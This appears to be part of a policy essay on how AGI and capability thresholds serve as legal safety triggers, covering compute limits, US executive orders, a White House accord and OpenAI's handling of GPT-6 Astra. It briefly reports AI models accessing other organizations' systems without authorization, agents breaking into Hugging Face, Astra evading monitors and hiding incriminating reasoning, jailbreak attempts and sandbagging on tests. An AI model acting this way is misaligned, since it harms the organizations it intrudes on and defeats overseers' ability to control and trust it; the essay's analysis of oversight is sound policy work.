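All three laws assume that a model trained with more compute is usually more capable. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence against relying heavily on this assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model.

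Those models are not "frontier models" under California's SB 53, so the law did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway, so the gap had little practical effect. But a less transparent company with equally good methods could lawfully release a leading model without publishing a report.

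The EU's lower threshold would cover any of these Claude models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can calculate training compute accurately, but outsiders depend on what they disclose, and Kaplan did not give a figure for each model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the models fall between the two thresholds. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had usually been too high. A regulator relying on such estimates could treat a model as covered when it was not, or waste time investigating it.

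Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a particular ability to a third each year, and training a model with that ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today. Next year it would take only 10²⁶, which no longer exceeds the American threshold. After four years it would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The ability would be just as dangerous, and many more developers could afford to train a model that has it.

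Cheaper computing power creates the opposite problem. As chips improve, more companies can train models above a fixed threshold, even if those models are far behind the leading ones. Provisions for revising thresholds help with both problems. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the Act's 10²⁵ threshold when technological developments make that necessary, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. But lowering a threshold to cover efficient models would also include more weak ones, so no single number can fix both errors.

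Developers can also transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one through distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one. The smaller model may then need far less training compute than one would expect from its abilities. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

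A model's abilities also depend on what happens after training, which a threshold for training compute does not reflect. For example, better software around the model greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with no additional training compute. Users can also let a model reason for longer or run many copies of it.

Compute still has advantages as a first filter. A developer can plan around it before training begins, while abilities can't be tested until a model exists. Gato's training compute could be calculated from four published numbers, but judging its competence requires arguing about hundreds of tasks. A small company training a model with 10²¹ operations can be confident that it is exempt from the American laws without hiring a lawyer. But Kaplan's figures show that a regulator should not treat a model as safe merely because it falls below the threshold.

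The EU is better prepared for this problem than California because the Commission can designate a capable model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, while SB 53 has no equivalent way to add a particular model. But the Commission needs enough staff and technical knowledge to find such a model, and the developer may be the only one with good evidence of its capabilities.

### "Super Intelligence" as a label

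The US federal government has adopted a grander term without any test for it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI." Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump had also asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence," and that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

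The executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" keeps the existing definition in federal law, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. That definition covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, in pursuit of goals set by humans. It has no minimum for breadth, depth or autonomy, so it includes both a program that recommends films and Gato, which made decisions in hundreds of virtual environments and a real one.

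Superintelligence usually means an ability beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. The order instead applies the name of Morris and colleagues' highest level to everything from simple software upward. It creates no duties for developers, so the mistake doesn't directly affect safety. It could do more harm to public understanding, since a company could call an ordinary product "Super Intelligence" and be using the government's own definition.

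The order may eventually lead to a real definition. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to draft one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by the first week of December, though Kratsios could have submitted one privately. On December 6, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the order's original wording as the definition.

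Agencies and lawmakers have not adopted the new vocabulary consistently. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about its AI supply-chain initiative and in an Energy Department announcement. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence." Wiley warns that the change could cause problems if federal language diverges from state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programs. A company operating in California might have to use both vocabularies to describe the same model, although its legal duties would not differ.

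*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, uses a much narrower meaning of generality. It would prohibit any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could easily be modified to do so. Its definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Despite the bill's title, the first part of the definition is close to a definition of AGI, because a system would only need to match people.

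Penalties under the bill would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, so the details missing from its definition matter. "A broad range" might mean half of all cognitive tasks or nearly all of them, and "human" might refer to the average adult or an expert. GPT-6 Astra would arguably qualify on one reading and not on another. The bill would create a federal agency that could settle such questions, but developers would need answers before they started training.

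### The voluntary accord

On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

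1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

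The accord also calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

The agreement creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding," and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start." Under SB 53, by contrast, a company that breaks its published safety framework can face a penalty.

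The companies set deadlines on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

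An audit of a company's controls could be more useful than another published document, because an outsider would examine whether the controls work. Its value will depend on the auditor's access and on what happens if the auditor finds a serious problem. The accord leaves it to the company's board to make sure such problems are fixed. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that access is not enough if the company can redact the evidence.

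The accord's commitments apply to "frontier models," for which the companies have announced no compute threshold or test of ability. Coverage therefore depends largely on which companies signed. One advantage over a compute threshold is that Anthropic cannot leave the accord's scope by training a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But a company that did not sign, such as Amazon or Microsoft, has made no commitment under the accord, even if it trains a more capable model than any of the six signatories.

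## Obligations triggered by one dangerous ability

A company or government can require safeguards without deciding whether a system is AGI. It chooses a dangerous field, such as hacking or biological weapons, sets a level of ability in that field, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches it. AI companies call this level a capability threshold. Because the threshold is based on depth in one field, a model's skills in other fields don't affect whether it has been reached.

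### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, reportedly because he thought it would hinder American companies competing with China. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), that draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The final version reduced the maximum to 30 days.

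The order's text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities."
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes this determination after consulting other officials.
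3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which could happen long before the public release. The order also bars reading this section as authority to require a license or permit to develop or release a model.

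The term "covered frontier model" therefore has a test, a threshold and a judge, but the test and threshold are secret, and the order attaches no duties to the label. Christopher Koopman, a policy analyst quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), objects that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all," because a developer can refuse to hand over access but can't refuse the label. He is right, although the NSA would have difficulty testing an unreleased model without the developer's help.

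The NSA director's double role is a more serious weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes giving the technical assessment to federally funded research centers, which do not rely on AI developers for funding, and leaving the final decision to the government. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Neither change would require the government to reveal its test questions.

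### How the government has applied the order

Officials showed the finished framework to AI companies on August 4. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) adds that the public did not know the thresholds, which models were included or who the trusted partners were. Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

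The secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. For example, they cannot tell whether the NSA has designated GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI put the model at its highest level for cybersecurity.

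Models with downloadable weights were exempt from the framework in August, though Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering including them. The exemption is a large gap because a developer cannot withdraw or monitor a model that people have already downloaded. The framework also depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces," as a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and Chinese developers have little reason to want that. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of further gaps if major American developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

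The government's most forceful actions came before the framework existed. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, concludes that the program is voluntary "in name only." The June controls showed every developer that the government could take a model off the market under other laws, which may make a government request hard to refuse. The controls cannot have been a penalty for refusing to join the framework, since agencies did not finish it until August. The program affects companies much as licensing would, but it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that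 a licensing law would normally provide.

The Commerce Department also tests models under separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers supply versions with weaker safeguards for these tests. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping, so a tester who saw only refusals would underestimate the danger from someone who bypassed its safeguards.

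### The companies' biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for an ability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that was impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and automated AI research all qualify.

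Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The table uses the 2025 editions of all three companies' policies. Anthropic has revised its policy since then, but OpenAI was still applying its 2025 cyber thresholds in September 2026.

| Policy and field | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats | Strong security, and protection against misuse before release |
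| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat without human intervention | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | As for biology, plus protection against the model's own misbehavior in large-scale internal use |
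| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stronger protection against theft and misuse |
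| Anthropic, cyber | No formal threshold, only a commitment to investigate the ability | Further assessment |
| DeepMind, weapons | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Tighter security, and a documented safety argument before release |
| DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | The same |

DeepMind's thresholds are the hardest to apply because they rely on expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well others would defend against it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe what the model lets someone do, which testers can study more directly. Both companies' biological thresholds also depend on who is getting help. A model that saves a specialist a week of reading may be less dangerous than one that gives a novice a specialist's skills, because there are far more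 novices.

Each company judges its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer, and DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies.

Testers cannot measure the most dangerous biological abilities directly, since nobody can responsibly ask a volunteer to make a weapon, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and EU law, explains that some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has it. OpenAI has sometimes applied safeguards because it could not rule the ability out. Anthropic did the same in May 2025,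 when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections without having determined that the model needed them.

The two OpenAI documents also differ in scope. The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds, so it can cover an efficient model that California's law would not cover. The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the framework does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

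### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company decided whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI first reported that the model might reach that level and then gathered more evidence. Astra's perfect score on the public ExploitBench test was not enough, because the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold.

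OpenAI slowed Astra's release, restricted access to its strongest cyber skills, delayed parts of its development and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses software that looks for misuse and watches accounts it considers risky.

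The company also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, in case it misbehaves without being told to. Agents running an OpenAI cyber test had already misbehaved this way when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a simulation based on that incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to, and that it revealed less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did.

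The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The limits also block some legitimate work by organizations trying to fix their own software, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI did what its policy required. The 2025 framework calls for the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and then continued on a smaller scale. It restarted a large training run for a future version on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released Astra on September 3. OpenAI could argue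 that adequate safeguards were in place by then, but the 2025 framework did not specify what they would be. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the company was setting the standard while deciding whether its own product met it.

### Narrow models that could be dangerous

Biological models that can do little outside their field provide some of the strongest evidence for thresholds in one field. Researchers train these models on DNA or protein sequences for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect an organism or designing new molecules. Such a model may be unable to write a sentence, but a specialist could in principle misuse its predictions to make a pathogen more dangerous.

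President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required companies to report safety information to the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousandth of that, 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A month later the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, introduced Evo 2, a DNA model with about 40 billion weights. Its training data came to about 9.3 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of its training compute is:

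6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the old biological threshold but only about a fiftieth of the general one. Compute is also a crude measure of biological danger. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Including those genomes could have made the model more dangerous with hardly any change in its compute. The word "mainly" would also have been a weakness, because a developer could have avoided the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text to the training data.

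Current rules would probably miss a dangerous DNA model. It would not be general enough to fall under the EU's or California's rules, and Executive Order 14409 tests only for cyber ability. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, who might not know how to use a DNA model. Its Critical threshold covers help for experts, but OpenAI's policy binds only OpenAI. To cover such models, a government would need a test for biological ability that applied to universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

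Gato, by contrast, was broad but could not write useful software or give reliable scientific advice, so it was far below every threshold in the table. Even perfect performance on all 596 of its control tasks would not have changed this, because the ability to play Atari games and stack blocks would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

### Do particular abilities matter more than breadth?

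Evo 2 and Gato illustrate the main argument for regulating particular abilities. An AI system adds to the danger of an attack by doing or teaching a step that the attackers could not otherwise manage, regardless of its skill at unrelated tasks. Testing for that step therefore measures the danger more accurately than counting everything the system can do, and the result indicates which protection is needed. OpenAI could restrict Astra's advanced hacking without restricting its help with spreadsheets, whereas a finding that Astra was AGI would not have identified what to restrict.

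The usual reply is that developers train models on so much varied material that the models acquire abilities nobody intended or tested for. A list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Even OpenAI sets no separate thresholds for nuclear weapons or long autonomous operations, which it lists as areas for further research, and its approach to large-scale manipulation is still exploratory. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because better software or instructions may later bring out more abilities.

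How models gained cyber skill in 2026 supports much of this reply. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it attributed the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to training aimed at hacking. OpenAI's account of Astra describes the model's cyber skill in detail but does not explain how the model acquired it, so deliberate training may have played a part. OpenAI did treat all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, two fields with little in common, as one would expect if general improvement raises many abilities together.

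The change was also fast. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber ability in February. In June, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had not reached the Critical level, but by September Astra had reached it. A company that tested its models for hacking ability only once a year could have missed the change.

The general improvements that Anthropic described were improvements in depth. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing the program, so a model that becomes excellent at programming will probably become good at hacking, whether or not its developer wants it to. Gato's broad training produced no comparable unexpected ability. Strong reasoning and coding predict unexpected abilities much better than the number of tasks or modalities does.

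The reply is therefore a good reason to test capable general models for many dangers, repeatedly and before there is evidence of a problem. It is a weaker reason to impose the same safeguards on every broad system, because a developer has to know what a model can do before choosing a useful protection. It also doesn't help with a model like Evo 2, because tests limited to general systems would never include it.

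## Which definitions make good safety triggers

A good safety trigger covers dangerous systems, excludes harmless ones and applies before any harm occurs. It is measurable, and a developer can avoid it only by making the system safer. Whoever decides whether a system meets it has no stake in the answer, and the duty it imposes reduces the danger the system poses.

### Why these criteria matter

A rule that applied to every AI system would catch all the dangerous ones, but most of the effort of enforcing it would be wasted on harmless software. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, feared that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down the focus" on superintelligence.

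A safety trigger can reasonably catch more harmless systems when the duty it imposes is cheap, such as notifying a regulator. Suppose an unchecked dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage on average, and a $2 million safety test would prevent it. Testing is worthwhile if more than one in 500 tested models is dangerous. If the only effective safeguard were a delay that cost the developer $200 million, more than one in five delayed models would have to be dangerous, so the trigger would need to be more precise.

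A trigger that applies on the day of release is often too late, because protecting a model's weights against theft can take months and developers use their models internally before selling them.

Measurement is a weak point even for well-designed triggers. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, said in a call for proposals that commitments to act once a model reaches some ability depend on accurate tests, and warned that such tests were "not on track" for this role. Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one of the more direct ways to test for biological weapons risk, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with or without the model's help, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

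Such experiments need a lot of people because chance can produce large differences between small groups. Suppose six of 20 novices succeed with the model and two of 20 without it, a threefold difference. If the model were useless and eight of the 40 people succeeded anyway, a gap at least that large in the model's favor would still appear by chance about 12% of the time.

Most tests of general AI guard against scores that are too high. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give no credit to a system that has memorized the answers. A safety trigger needs to guard against scores that are too low, because a low score could let a developer avoid a safety duty. The developer could give the model poor instructions or train it to fail certain questions. A capable model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

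OpenAI's board had a stake in whether a system counted as AGI when it could end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. Any company that decides whether its own product needs a delay has a similar conflict of interest. Governments aren't automatically neutral either. The NSA doesn't sell models, but it might want to use a model's hacking ability in its own operations.

The duty has to match the specific danger, because most safeguards work against only one kind of problem. Better protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from asking for help with an attack, and screening customers doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving without being asked to.

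### Six definitions applied to four systems

The table applies one version of each definition to four systems. The biological model is a hypothetical copy of Evo 2 whose training data includes viruses that infect humans, which Evo 2's developers left out. The chatbot is GPT-6 Astra answering one request at a time. The agent is Astra working for days with permission to act.

| Definition | Gato | Biological model | Frontier chatbot | Same model as an agent |
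|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: hundreds of tasks | Catches it needlessly | Misses it: one field | Catches it | Catches it |
| Depth with breadth: Competent AGI | Spares it: too shallow | Misses it: too narrow | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| Economic value: OpenAI's Charter | Spares it: no market value | Misses it: one kind of work | Misses it: not autonomous | Unclear: depends on which work counts |
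| Autonomy: works alone for days | Spares it: short tasks only | Misses it: takes no actions | Misses it: only answers | Catches it |
| Compute with modality: EU presumption of systemic risk | Spares it: too little compute | Misses it: produces DNA, not language | Probably catches it: compute undisclosed | Probably catches it: compute undisclosed |
| One dangerous ability: hacking or biology | Spares it: no such ability | Catches it if the test covers help for experts | Catches it: hacking | Catches it: hacking |

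Gato passes only the breadth test, and raising the number of tasks required would not reliably exclude it. DeepMind could have met almost any threshold by adding thousands more virtual rooms to the training data, without making Gato more dangerous.

Five of the six definitions make the reverse error with the biological model, missing it because they test for generality, value across the economy or independent action. Legislators could partly repair the compute test by adding DNA and protein sequences to its list of outputs and lowering the threshold for models that produce them, much as Biden's 2023 order did. But telling the real Evo 2 from the hypothetical copy would still require testing what each model can do with viruses.

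The definitions classify the chatbot and the agent inconsistently, even though both have the same weights. This inconsistency is useful because the two uses create different dangers. A criminal could get hacking advice from either, so safeguards against misuse should cover both. The agent could also do damage that nobody requested, so it needs limited permissions and close monitoring. An autonomy test is a suitable trigger for these additional controls, but it should not be the only safety trigger.

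Whether Astra meets an economic definition of AGI is unclear, for reasons that have little to do with danger. It falls well short of the Charter's definition if the work of nurses and drivers counts, but being unable to do that work would not make it less useful to someone attacking a hospital's network. If only computer work counts, GDPval suggests that leading models already outperform people on most tasks, while the Remote Labor Index suggests that they do not.

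### Combining tests

A law can apply to a system only if it meets all of several tests, or if it meets any one of them. Suppose a dangerous system has three properties, and each property has a test that detects it 90% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, a trigger that requires all three positive results will catch the system 73% of the time (0.9³), while one that requires any single positive result will catch it 99.9% of the time.

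The stricter trigger raises fewer false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless system 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the stricter trigger flags 0.1% of harmless systems and the looser one flags 27%. In practice the errors will probably not be independent, since poor software around a model can lower all its scores at once, and that would make the two triggers more alike.

It may be better to use the tests in sequence. A simple screen, such as training compute or the presence of pathogen genomes in the data, would determine which developers have to test their models for dangerous abilities. The results would then determine which safeguards they need. It is acceptable for the screen to flag many harmless models because flagged models only have to be tested, and developers would face a serious delay only if the tests found evidence of danger.

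This sequence also has a weakness, because nobody tests the models that the screen misses. If the screen catches nine of ten dangerous models and the tests detect 90% of those, about eight of the ten will get safeguards. Developers can also get more ability from the same compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some training methods add more ability per unit of compute than others, and that training a model to reason probably adds the most. A regulator therefore also needs the power to call in a model that the screen missed, as the European Commission can.

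### Aguirre's overlap of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a definition in which obligations increase as a system combines more dangerous properties. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to depth. Full AGI would have all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

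Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. They would also have to provide extensive guarantees of safety and control before development and deployment. More limited systems would face lighter oversight, and "safe harbors" would protect their developers from strict liability.

Aguirre's definition fits the four systems in the table fairly well when the danger is loss of control. Gato has broad scope and acts in a closed loop, but it is too weak at most tasks to count as intelligent. The biological model has only depth, the chatbot has depth and generality, and the agent has depth, generality and autonomy. The definition therefore separates the chatbot from the agent, which neither the depth test nor the compute test does.

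A trigger that requires all three properties also lets developers reduce both their obligations and the danger. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI," which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three. A company could avoid the strictest rules by selling an excellent medical AI that leaves every decision to a doctor. That would do more for safety than avoiding a trigger by using slightly less compute in training.

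But regulators would need three tests, and they already struggle to agree on one. Autonomy depends on how a customer uses the model, generality depends on how testers divide the tasks, and intelligence depends on which people testers choose for comparison. The "most capable humans" are an especially difficult standard, because testers would have to recruit some of the world's best people in every field.

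The three properties also have to occur together on the same tasks. Suppose a system performs at expert level on 60% of tasks and can complete 60% of tasks unaided. It could do anywhere from 20% to 60% of tasks both expertly and unaided. At the low end, it might work alone mostly on routine tasks and need constant help with difficult ones. The two scores don't show the overlap, so testers would have to measure it directly.

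Counting properties works less well for misuse. The biological model has only one of the three, yet it might help a specialist make a more dangerous pathogen. Aguirre would still apply oversight in proportion to risk, but someone would have to test the model to identify that risk. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a pandemic, because the damage could far exceed everything the developer owns.

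Besides using the definition, Aguirre would have governments cap the computing power used to train and run AI, with controls built into the chips to help enforce the caps. Few companies make the specialized hardware, so he thinks governments could verify compliance. Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy or intelligence, but the caps would share the weaknesses of other compute thresholds as training methods improve.

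### The case against any AGI threshold

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think the search for an AGI threshold is a mistake. In their May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that people cannot agree on whether AGI exists because it does not mark a sudden change in the properties or effects of AI. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

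Events since then support much of this. Brockman's announcement in September 2026 changed nothing, while the finding about Astra's hacking ability led to restrictions on its release. OpenAI's leaders have moved toward a similar view. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as only one step in a gradual progression toward more useful AI. It says that sudden jumps would instead call for treating each system with far more caution than its apparent power warrants. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a much weaker language model that it initially withheld over concerns about malicious use. The company now expects to learn from each system how to make the next one safe. The blog post *Why there is no AGI* quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super-useful term."

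Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI's effects will depend on how quickly it spreads through the economy. In the summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), meaningful effects will come from "long-term diffusion, not sudden breakthroughs." This argument is more convincing for productivity than for safety. A hospital needs years to reorganize its work around a new model, but a criminal group can start using one the day it comes out. AI research can also speed up inside a single laboratory before any customer has the model. Particular dangers can therefore change suddenly even without an AGI milestone.

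In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus," in which researchers who use the same word seem to share a goal but want different things. Another is "generality debt," which builds up when people postpone difficult engineering and social decisions because they expect a general system to settle them later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that the goal of AGI makes choices about values look purely technical. They want researchers to set more specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

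AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a political version of this criticism. The institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society and makes the industry's current path look inevitable.

These criticisms of AGI as a goal do not by themselves rule it out as a trigger, since a government can regulate something without encouraging anyone to build it. But lawmakers can incur generality debt too. A legislature that reserves its strictest rules for AGI postpones deciding which harms those rules should prevent, and may find out too late that a narrower system could cause them.

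### Drawing a line through gradual change

The usual reply is that the law often needs a fixed limit even when the underlying change is gradual. Most American states set the legal limit for drivers at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, and the law usually treats people as adults from eighteen, although both impairment and maturity increase gradually. Fixed limits let people know in advance what the law requires and prevent officials from treating similar cases differently.

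This is a good defense of thresholds in general, but a weaker defense of an AGI threshold. The alcohol limit works because police can measure alcohol quickly and because crash risk rises with it. AGI has no agreed measurement, and the measurable definitions are only loosely related to specific dangers. A limit on hacking ability also sets a cutoff on a gradual scale, but it is based on something closer to the harm.

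A law can also set several thresholds. A single threshold that triggers heavy duties gives developers a strong reason to stay just below it, and spreading those duties across several thresholds reduces the benefit of avoiding any one of them. Tax brackets work similarly, because each higher rate applies only to income above its threshold.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds for AI systems that exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company's wish to keep people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes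 relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

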